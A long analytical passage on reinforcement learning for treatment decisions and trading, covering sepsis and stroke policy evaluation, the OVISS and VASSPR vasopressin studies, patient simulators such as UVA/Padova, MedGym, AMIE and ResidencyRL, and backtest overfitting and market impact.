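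The program learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions, with each patient's record divided into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering algorithm put the patient into one of 750 states, each a group of patients with similar measurements. The program could choose among 25 combinations of doses, five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. Its reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. With so few states, the program could count how often each treatment led from one state to another and calculate the best policy for those counts.

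The researchers produced 500 candidate policies, estimated their values with weighted importance sampling, and chose one whose value was high even at the lower end of its uncertainty range. They then evaluated it on records of patients from other hospitals. Its estimated value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' policy. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

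That last finding is weak evidence for the program's recommendations. Doctors give the highest doses to patients who are deteriorating, so patients who got much more than the program recommended would tend to die more often even if its recommendations were worthless.

The importance sampling estimate becomes unreliable over long sequences because few patients' treatment matches the recommended policy at every step. A patient followed for 48 hours contributes 12 decisions, each with 25 options. If doctors picked the recommended option 30% of the time, independently at each step, only one patient in about 1.9 million would match throughout. Real doses often stay the same from one step to the next, so matches are more common than that, but many of them will be patients who were well enough to need no vasopressor. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*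 (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used sepsis as an example to show how an impressive evaluation can depend on a handful of patients.

Rhee adds that the AI Clinician paper reports no check with FQE, though the paper predates the 2019 guidelines for more careful evaluation. The four-hour steps are another reason for doubt, because policies trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated doctor in Frost and colleagues' simulated diabetes trial.

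Luo, Pan and colleagues ran a broader test in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024). In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records, they found that the apparent performance of learned policies changed greatly with the evaluation method and with how they defined states and rewards. In some cases a random policy scored better than the learned ones. A high score on such records is therefore poor evidence that the AI Clinician's advice was good, though these results don't prove that it was bad.

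Members of the original team later studied the program's safety and how doctors respond to such advice. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four kinds of hazardous decision. They found that the AI Clinician made three of the four kinds less often than doctors did, and found no significant difference for the fourth. This is reassuring about dangers that doctors can list in advance.

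Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs for patients shown on a computer screen. Seeing an AI recommendation changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation did not change it further. The team then tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors in a simulation suite. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If doctors follow such advice, errors in the evaluation will reach patients, and explanations may not stop them. None of these studies measured whether the program saves lives.

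### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Rhee studied how a standard evaluation can go wrong, using a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 people admitted after new national guidelines in 2018. All had ischaemic strokes, in which a clot blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. Doctors choose drugs to prevent further clots in the acute phase and again at discharge, and practice varies widely between hospitals.

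The reward depended mainly on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Dividing the score by six and making it negative gives a reward between −1 and 0. The standard version also subtracted 0.3 for death and added 0.1 for an excellent recovery. Rhee trained the main policy with conservative Q-learning and used FQE to estimate how much better it was than the doctors' policy. The table shows how the estimate changed with the reward.

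| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, from disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, compared with a forecast | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Both disability and early worsening, compared with forecasts | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

A researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a highly statistically significant improvement. But if the whole gain of 0.0101 came from less disability, it would amount to only 0.06 points on the Rankin scale. The p-value also overstates the certainty, because Rhee calculated it from 15 evaluations that reused overlapping groups of patients.

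For the lower rows, Rhee trained a model to forecast each patient's disability from 743 facts recorded before treatment. The forecasts explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Subtracting the forecast from the actual score gives a reward for doing better than expected, so a mild stroke alone no longer produces a high reward. Rhee calls the problem this corrects "reward-embedded confounding". Adjusting the disability score alone more than eliminated the gain in the second row.

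In principle, though, subtracting the forecast should not change the difference between policies. The forecast is fixed before treatment begins, so subtracting it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The difference did change, which suggests that FQE had not properly separated the patients' prognosis from the effects of treatment. The adjusted reward also leaves out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for an excellent recovery, which may account for some of the fall.

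Rhee's second test, on 35,744 patients, avoids that difficulty. It used disability after one year and left the extra terms out of both versions. The estimated gain was +0.0133 before the adjustment and −0.0004 after it. This considerably strengthens the case against the apparent improvement.

The adjustment might also remove some of a real benefit if the forecasting model picks up part of the treatment's effect. Rhee cautiously estimates that the model absorbs 27% of it. Correcting for that would raise the final figure from 0.0025 to about 0.0034, still only a third of the original. Another method, which estimated treatment effects directly without reinforcement learning, also lost most of its apparent benefit (75–90%) after adjustment, and a separate analysis found no significant reduction in further strokes.

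The usual check for confounding did not reveal the problem. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which would normally mean that only a very strong unrecorded confounder could explain the gain. But E-values concern unrecorded factors, and the severity of these strokes was recorded. Rhee also divided the gain by its standard error before converting it to a risk ratio. With this method, a tiny gain can get a large E-value if the estimate is precise, so 18.37 is not comparable with E-values calculated from ordinary death rates.

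A sequential method may have had little to learn from these records, because the patient's recorded state did not change between the two decisions in 98.3% of the data. Rhee suggests that simpler methods would suit such records better. There were hints of a larger benefit in some patients, depending on how severe their stroke was, but Rhee treats this as an idea to test in a trial.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

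In septic shock, sepsis lowers blood pressure so far that the organs may not get enough blood. Doctors normally begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if the first is not enough. International guidelines recommend vasopressin as the second drug but do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Some doctors add it when norepinephrine reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), according to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) in *ABC'S of AI*.

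*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. Of the study's 14,453 patients, the program learned from 3,608 at five California hospitals. The researchers kept the rest for evaluation, including 10,217 from 227 other hospitals. Every hour for up to 120 hours, the program could start vasopressin or wait. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

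The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients at the other hospitals, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would have started the drug a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for the doctors, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min. Its average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of death were lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

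The gain of 31 points is hard to interpret as lives saved. Murray and colleagues report that the scoring deducted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine, and they point out that such small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh a death. If survival added nothing beyond avoiding the penalty, even preventing every death could not produce a gain of 31, so at least part of the improvement would have to come from better measurements during treatment.

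The odds ratio matters more because it concerns deaths. Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the patients to adjust for recorded differences that changed from hour to hour, which is much better than just comparing patients whose treatment matched the rule with those whose treatment didn't. But Murray and colleagues note that the data left out antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A patient who gets the right antibiotic early is more likely to survive, however vasopressin is used.

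The E-value in OVISS was only 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both treatment and death. Good hospital care could easily be such a factor, although the researchers tried to allow for it by adding features of the hospitals and intensive care units. The formula above gives the same E-value if an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, the usual approximation when deaths are common.

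They also checked whether the analysis would find an effect where there should be none, using whether patients died in an odd or an even block of time. This check can reveal some faults in the method, but it is unlikely to reveal confounding by severity, because more seriously ill patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than in an even one.

A much smaller study shows that patients treated according to a rule can survive more often for reasons unrelated to the rule's quality. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among the 98 patients whose treatment followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the other 57. But treatment also counted as following the protocol if a patient stayed below the threshold and got no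 vasopressin. The study's percentages imply that at least 63 of the 98 were such patients. Most of the 57 had needed high doses of norepinephrine, so they were probably sicker.

After adjustment for measures of severity, patients treated against the protocol still had 2.27 times the odds of death. De Nadal warns that confounding may remain and draws no causal conclusion. OVISS compared treatment hour by hour and had far more data, but the same kind of bias could produce an odds ratio as modest as 0.81.

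Evidence from other studies was mixed. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes findings that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, which Rimawi attributes to how sick they were, not to the exact timing. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, summarised by Murray and colleagues, found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). A larger benefit from changing the timing alone would be surprising. However, later analyses of one large trial suggested that vasopressin might help patients with less severe shock.

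Some readers took OVISS as support for starting vasopressin earlier in general. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* cites it alongside trials as a sign that doctors might start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines suggest. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, was more cautious. She said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

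### A trial of earlier vasopressin

A randomised trial of vasopressin timing was already under way when OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The trial, VASSPR (NCT06217562), took place in 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One group started vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other group waited until the equivalent dose reached 0.4 µg/kg/min. Both groups received the same fixed dose of vasopressin.

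The researchers assigned strategies to whole hospitals, choosing each hospital's first strategy at random and switching it every month. Patients kept the strategy their hospital was using when they entered the trial. This design removes most of the confounding found in OVISS, because how sick patients were did not determine which month they arrived. Doctors knew the assigned strategy and could depart from it for any patient, but the analysis kept all patients in their assigned groups.

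*Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, gives the trial's results, which the medical journal JAMA published in October 2026. Among 3,959 adults treated between February 2024 and July 2025, starting vasopressin earlier did not improve survival over 28 days, shorten hospital stays or improve recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment, but the researchers found that this had no significant effect on the outcomes that matter to patients. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

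If starting earlier had produced an effect as large as the association in OVISS, the trial would probably have detected it. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. The trial had nearly twice as many patients, which reduces the detectable difference to roughly 4 points. If 33% of patients die, the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would lower this to 28.5%, or by 4.5 points. The trial could have missed a benefit of one or two points, which would still matter for such a common disease.

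The comparison is not exact, because VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. A fixed threshold treats two patients on the same dose of norepinephrine alike, while the learned rule also uses their other measurements. The norepinephrine dose at which the rule would start vasopressin varies widely around its median of 0.20. A quarter of the patients would have started at 0.08 or below, earlier than in either arm of the trial, and another quarter at 0.45 or above, later than in either. If early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, a fixed threshold could have no overall effect even though a rule that distinguished between them would save lives.

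Doctors were free to depart from the assigned strategy, which would also have made the two groups more alike. Some patients never needed enough norepinephrine for the choice to matter. Peltan and colleagues expected about 30% to stay below even the lower threshold.

Still, the trial counts against the simplest explanation of the OVISS result, that doctors generally start vasopressin too late and give it to too few people. The learned rule differed from doctors mainly in starting vasopressin earlier and giving it to more patients, and making the same change across a whole hospital system did not help. If the rule does save lives, the benefit probably comes from choosing the right patients and the right time for each. Neither the odds ratio in OVISS nor the trial can separate that benefit from confounding. A trial could test for it by assigning some hospitals to the learned rule and others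 to a fixed threshold that gives vasopressin to about the same number of patients.

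## Training on simulated patients

A trial of the OVISS rule would take years and could compare only a few ways of giving vasopressin. With simulated patients, a program could try any number of rules, including treatments no doctor has given, and start again with the same patient after every mistake. AlphaZero had this kind of practice, but nobody knows all the rules of the human body, so what the program learns depends on the source of the simulator's predictions.

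Some simulators calculate a patient's response from physiological equations, such as those for how quickly insulin lowers blood glucose. They typically err by omission, since the simulated body can't react in any way the designers left out.

Other simulators are statistical models fitted to hospital records. They predict a patient's next state from the present state and the treatment, so they need no theory of the disease, but they reproduce the confounding in the records. In the earlier example, doctors gave a useless drug mostly to the severely ill. In a simulator fitted to those records without a measure of severity, 52% of patients would die on the drug and 28% without it. A program trained on this simulator would learn to withhold the drug, and more practice would only reinforce the mistake. Treatments missing from the records cause a similar problem. If a simulator used the earlier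 guess that the untried treatment C cures 75% of patients, when it really cures 20%, about 7,500 of 10,000 simulated patients would recover on C, and the guess would look like the result of a very large trial.

Language models can also play patients, drawing on what people have written about illness. They can discuss almost any complaint, but they may reproduce stereotypes, answer more helpfully than a real patient would, or contradict the facts of the case.

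### Insulin and the UVA/Padova simulator

The best-established patient simulator is for type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas produces too little insulin. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova developed it to test the "artificial pancreas", a closed loop in which a program reads a glucose sensor and sets an insulin pump's dose. The review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how the simulator links equations for the stomach, the gut, glucose and insulin, and imitates sensor and pump errors. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), whose parameters come from distributions that describe real people with the disease.

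In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* says that the FDA also accepts it for preclinical trials of some modified insulins and glucose sensors. Preclinical trials come before tests on people, so a controller that does well in the simulator still has to go through human trials. The 2012 review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. It recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations, check that a controller is stable and rule out inefficient designs.

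The simulator is fast enough for reinforcement learning. *Diabetes Technology* reports that it simulates 24 hours of closed-loop control in under two seconds. At that speed, 1,000 processors could in about a day simulate 44 million patient-days, one for each of AlphaZero's chess games.

According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the dawn phenomenon, an early-morning rise in glucose. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. A program trained only on those versions would not have learned that a patient may need different doses at different times of day. The 2017 version added these rhythms, and its simulated days closely matched readings from real patients' sensors.

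Researchers now use the simulator to develop controllers that learn. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines deep reinforcement learning, a safety limiter and model predictive control, which chooses doses by predicting their effects. The test used 10 adults and 10 children from the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source version of UVA/Padova. Such a test can show how a controller performs under sensor drift, pump delays and different meals, but not whether the simulator's equations are right, because those equations produce every patient's response.

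Insulin dosing is unusually well suited to simulation. Doctors understand the main mechanism, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller can partly compensate for simulator errors by cutting the dose when a real patient's glucose falls faster than expected. Sepsis is much harder to simulate because it affects many organs at once and depends on an infection that the usual measurements describe poorly.

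### MedGym: equations corrected by records

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, combine the two approaches. They begin with simplified equations for the patient's physiology and add a neural network, fitted to that patient's record, which corrects the equations where they don't match. A further network learns to predict the patient's state after any length of time:

next state = F(x, u, δt) + noise

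Here x is the patient's present state, u is the treatment, and δt is the time until the next decision. The noise grows with δt, because predictions further ahead are less certain. Including δt avoids the fixed time bins used in many sepsis studies.

MedGym has two tasks, treating sepsis and treating acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). In the sepsis task, a policy receives six measurements and controls three treatments. The simulated patients come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The reward depends mainly on the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure where lower is better, with a penalty for using vasopressors. In the hypotension task, the goal is to keep mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg, and the patients come from a dataset that is itself synthetic.

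Some policies learned online in the simulator, and others learned offline from records of an online policy acting in it. The table gives the average SOFA score after 96 hours of simulated sepsis for policies that made decisions at fixed intervals. The last three columns show whose simulated responses the policy learned from.

| Method | Test patients | The test patient's own | Similar patients' | All training patients' |
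|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 70 | 5.63 | 6.61 | 7.34 |
| Offline, guarded conservative Q-learning | 10 | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |
| Offline, deep Q-learning | 10 | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |

The online and offline rows cover different numbers of patients, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The online policy that produced the offline records is a fairer comparison. It scored 5.16 on the same 10 patients as the offline methods, better than either of them. Guarded conservative Q-learning came much closer to that score than deep Q-learning did.

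The column for the patient's own model shows an ideal result that no hospital could achieve, because Wang and colleagues fitted that model to the patient's entire stay, including what happened after treatment began. A new patient would get a policy trained on other patients, and online learning has no clear advantage with those policies.

In the hypotension task, neither offline nor online learning was consistently better. Among policies trained on all patients, the offline one kept blood pressure at or above 65 mmHg for 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the online one. Among policies trained on similar patients, the online one did better, with 77% compared with 62%. With 10 test patients and standard deviations of 30 points or more, these differences could easily be due to chance. The measure also doesn't account for pressure that is too high. The online policy that reached 77% had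 an average pressure of 81 mmHg, just above the target range.

None of these scores measures how real patients would respond. In one example covering 130 hours, the model fitted to all patients predicted a new patient's course with a normalised error of 0.85, where always predicting the average would score 1 on the usual definition. Confounding is also a problem. The equations may limit it, but the neural correction learns whatever they fail to explain, which can include the effect of an unrecorded illness that made doctors choose a higher dose. MedGym is useful for its intended purpose of comparing learning algorithms, but success there is not enough to justify using a policy to treat patients.

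### AMIE's practice conversations

A medical interview is easier to simulate than an illness, because a simulated patient only has to talk. Google trained AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model for medical conversations, partly on simulated interviews in which language models played both the doctor and the patient. A critic model commented on the doctor's performance, and the doctor model used those comments to try the consultation again. Google then fine-tuned AMIE on the improved dialogues and used the new version to generate more dialogues.

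*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., 2026) calls this self-play supervised fine-tuning. The model learned by imitating good dialogues rather than from wins and losses, as AlphaZero did. A consultation has no winner, so the critic's opinion has to replace a final score. Still, AMIE matched primary care doctors in history-taking, communication and diagnosis when both interviewed actors by text.

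A later version of AMIE has talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Boston clinic described their complaints to it by text before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. The doctor clarified or corrected something on three occasions, including one where AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. The study later appeared in *The Lancet* (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count, reporting that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

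For 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, the final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions, and for 55 it was the top suggestion. Doctors who compared the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's about as highly as the clinic's, though they found the clinic's plans more practical and cost-effective.

These results may slightly overstate AMIE's performance. The clinic's doctors were sent AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. In those cases, AMIE's suggestion would have counted as correct if the doctor had simply accepted it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, in the 46 cases that a test did confirm. The study also excluded patients with mental health complaints, patients known to be pregnant, and people without a suitable computer. On the other hand,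 only the doctors could examine the patients.

The results are encouraging for the use of language models as medical interviewers, but the study didn't test self-play. This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning, and its developers used simulated patients only to refine its instructions. Showing what self-play adds would require a randomised comparison of versions with and without the practice dialogues.

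### ResidencyRL: rewards for a whole consultation

ResidencyRL, which Google introduced in August 2026, uses reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole consultation, because imitating good replies one at a time does not teach a model when to stop asking questions or when to send a patient to hospital.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 57,000 cases covering 81 conditions, using a database of diseases and symptoms to keep them plausible. Each case includes a correct diagnosis, a medical history and a personality. In one, a 33-year-old woman named Wendi has swollen lips because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. She will mention only "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks which one. In the published example, the agent asks, identifies the cause and sends her to emergency care.

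Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, and the agent starts training from the same model. This is close to self-play, but only the agent learns, so the simulated patients never get better at hiding things. The two can exchange up to 60 messages. The agent can make up to eight calls to a documentation system, where it records its diagnosis, treatment plan and how urgently the patient needs care.

In 2,583 of the cases, the patient is deliberately difficult. Some of these adversarial patients, for example, play down heart attack symptoms and resist going to hospital, while others try to manipulate the doctor. At the lowest of three difficulty levels, the patient gives in after one direct question. At the highest, the patient keeps up the deception for several turns and opens up only to persistent, sympathetic questioning.

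After each consultation Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the transcript and documents against a rubric, with the facts of the case in front of it. The reward is

3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

where each part lies between 0 and 1. The agent loses 3 points for a harmful treatment and 2 for inventing clinical information. In adversarial cases it also loses 3 for missing a red flag, meaning a sign of a dangerous condition, and 3 for rating the case as less urgent than it is. Conversations of 30 turns or more cost up to 1 point, because the agent otherwise tends to ask about every possible symptom.

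An agent that scored 0.75 on every part would earn 2.25, but one missed red flag would reduce that to −0.75. Total penalties can't exceed 3, so a second grave mistake in the same consultation adds no further penalty.

The agent interviews each simulated patient several times from the beginning, which a doctor could not do with a real patient. Training then reinforces what the agent did in the consultations that scored above average. If four consultations scored 2.25, 2.0, 1.5 and −0.75, the average would be 1.25, so training would reinforce the first three and discourage the last.

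Liévin and colleagues tested the agent on 200 new adversarial cases:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took a harmful action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated the case as too little urgent | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The rate of missed red flags fell by 14 percentage points, a relative reduction of 31%. This is a substantial improvement, but the agent still missed a red flag in nearly a third of difficult cases, so it is not ready to work alone. On 200 ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

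The cases and scoring were also the same kind as in training, so these figures mainly show that the agent learned what the judge rewards. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on outside tests. In one, physicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted each. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of pairs and the original model in 10.3%. The trained agent's advantage was greatest in gathering information, where it won 90.7% of comparisons. It won 42.3% on the safety of the treatment plan and tied 54.6%.

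This is good evidence that the training improved more than scores from an automated judge. But the study compared the trained model with the untrained one, not with doctors, and the patients were still simulated. Asking more questions makes a transcript look thorough, and simulated patients don't get tired of answering. Oncologists who reviewed other consultations noticed that the agent often asked several questions at once, which might overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

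Tests of diagnostic accuracy on other groups' benchmarks showed smaller gains. CRAFT-MD presents the same cases either as a complete written description or through a conversation with a simulated patient. With the written description, the original model gave the right diagnosis in 81.3% of cases and the trained agent in 84.5%. In conversation, the figures were 58.1% and 62.8%. Training therefore narrowed the gap between the two formats only from about 23 percentage points to 22, surprisingly little for a method meant to teach interviewing. On AgentClinic cases derived from real hospital records, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, but this could be chance (p = 0.079).

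### How simulated patients differ from real ones

The physicians judged 99 of 100 ResidencyRL encounters realistic. But a program learns from thousands of encounters, and simulated patients who are each believable can still differ, as a group, from real patients.

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers used a language model to write and play patients being screened for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. They varied six demographic factors across 4,320 conversations. Anal sex appeared in the cases of 100% of gay men, 83% of bisexual men and 3% of heterosexual men. Some difference is realistic, but real groups are not that uniform. Someone who trained on these patients could learn to infer risk from identity instead of asking about behaviour.

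Checking finished conversations may not reveal such biases. The model wrote case histories in which women drank more alcohol, then played those women as drinking less, so the two errors cancelled out. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Sorich, 2026) examined 36,000 generated cases and found that newer reasoning models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes about disease.

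ResidencyRL samples its patients' age, sex and ethnicity from American population data, but a language model writes their habits and histories. Because long conversations reduce the reward, an agent could earn more by skipping questions whose answers it can guess from a stereotype. If only 3 in 100 simulated heterosexual men would answer yes to a question, asking them would rarely be worth a turn. The trained agent asks more about patients' lives than the original model did, so it has not taken this shortcut in general, but an average score would not show whether it asks some groups fewer of these questions.

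Disease frequencies also differ from reality. ResidencyRL draws each of its 81 conditions equally often, so a rare disease comes up as often as a common one. This gives the agent practice with dangerous cases, but it might also teach the agent to overestimate how common they are and order unnecessary tests.

Even a single simulated patient can depart from its script. Wendi's file describes her as a social drinker, but when the agent asks whether she smokes, drinks or uses drugs, she answers, "No, nothing else." Real patients also understate their drinking, but this case did not call for her to do so. The error was harmless here because alcohol had nothing to do with her swollen lips.

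In a trial published in November 2026, Yanagita and Uehara had 48 Japanese medical students interview a text-based patient played by GPT-4o and a human one played by a physician, in random order. Each student worked through the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, with both. Two specialists gave the students an average of 22.7 points with the AI patient and 23.9 with the human. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Students reported similar rapport with both, and said they took a more active part in questioning the AI.

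The trial shows that a score earned with a simulated patient is not interchangeable with one earned face to face. It didn't measure what the students learned or how they later did with real patients, so it doesn't show that practice with the AI patient is worse. The AI patient also ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. Nor can the trial separate the effect of AI from the effect of text, because the students could see and hear the physician, while the AI patient had no face or voice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (2026) similarly notes that text forces patients to put physical symptoms into words and loses information that a doctor would see or hear.

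The decisive test for agents trained in simulation is with real patients, and Liévin and colleagues have not yet tested ResidencyRL that way. Such tests are feasible because a supervised interview carries little risk. In Google Research's *SymptomAI*, 13,917 people took part in a randomised study of five experimental agents that asked about their symptoms. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced another randomised study, run with the care provider Included Health, that was still in progress in August 2026.

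### Conversation and the body's response

Language models can imitate a patient in an interview because they were trained on a lot of writing about being ill, including descriptions of chest pain, worried questions and evasive answers. The case file gives the model the facts about the patient. The imitation may be biased, but researchers can compare it with real conversations and correct it.

No text records how the body responds to a new treatment until somebody has received it. If a language model had played a patient in septic shock in early 2026 and the agent had started vasopressin early, the model could have described a convincing recovery, perhaps because it had read about OVISS. The VASSPR trial then found that earlier vasopressin did not improve survival. An agent that practised on the model's patients would have learned only what the literature suggested at the time, however many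 consultations it completed.

ResidencyRL avoids inventing patients' responses to treatment by ending the consultation once the agent submits a treatment plan. The agent gets no test results and doesn't learn whether the patient got better. The judge scores the plan against what is already known about the case. This can teach an agent to ask about lisinopril and stop it, as textbooks advise, but not to discover a better treatment.

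Equations can go somewhat further, since they can predict the effects of a new dosing schedule for a drug whose action they already describe. But a new drug requires new measurements. To add insulin degludec, a long-acting insulin, to the UVA/Padova simulator, researchers had to model how the body absorbs it, using data from people with type 1 diabetes who had already taken repeated doses.

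## Training in simulated markets

Developers of simulated markets have much better records to work from than developers of simulated patients. Exchanges log every order, cancellation and trade, often to the nanosecond. The simplest way to train a trading agent is to replay these logs. At each step the agent sees the recorded prices and chooses what to buy or sell, and its reward depends on how those prices changed next. A backtest runs a finished strategy through past data in the same way.

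In a replay of recorded market data, other traders can't react to the agent. Suppose sellers offer 500 shares at $100.01 and 500 more at $100.02. A replay can calculate that an agent buying all 1,000 pays an average of $100.015 per share. But at the next step the replay returns to the log, in which nobody bought those shares, so the agent may be able to buy them again at the same price. In a real market those offers would be gone. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), recorded order books are enough to model how an order uses up existing offers, but not how other traders adjust to it. Many training environments leave out that adjustment, and some ignore market impact altogether.

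### The best of many backtests

A trading agent has only one market history to learn from, whereas every game AlphaZero played was new. Researchers usually try many versions of a strategy on that history, and the best version will look good by chance even if none has any skill.

The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A strategy without skill has a true ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over T years typically differs from the true one by about 1/√T, or 0.5 for a four-year test. If the results of such tests are independent, the best of 10 strategies without skill will have a measured ratio of about 0.8 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.6, which would be excellent if it were genuine.

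Keeping the last few years of data for a final test helps only if researchers use them once. Zhu and Cai point out that researchers can easily underestimate the search with language-model agents, because it includes every prompt, random seed, model version and choice of stocks and dates that anyone tried. A language model's training data may also describe the events it is supposed to predict. Even ordinary programs can get information from the future if the dates in the data are slightly wrong. Zhu and Cai describe a published strategy whose excess return disappeared when other researchers corrected such an error.

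### The square-root law of market impact

Researchers can make a replay more realistic by charging the agent for moving the price. Large investors usually split an order into many small pieces, and the average effect of the whole order follows a simple rule:

impact ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, the typical size of its daily price change. Q is the size of the order, V is the total number of shares traded in a day, and Y is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. With Y at 1 and volatility at 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%. Quadrupling the order therefore doubles the price move but multiplies the total extra cost by about eight, because the trader buys four times as many shares and pays twice as much extra for each.

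The best evidence for the square root comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which analysed the orders of every account trading liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Sato and Kanazawa treated an account's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one large order. They estimated the power of Q separately for each stock in each of two periods, which gave 2,299 estimates with an average of 0.489. Artificial data in which the power was exactly one half also gave 0.489, so the shortfall from one half comes from the estimation method. Y averaged 0.84, which would reduce the price moves in the example to 0.17% and 0.34%.

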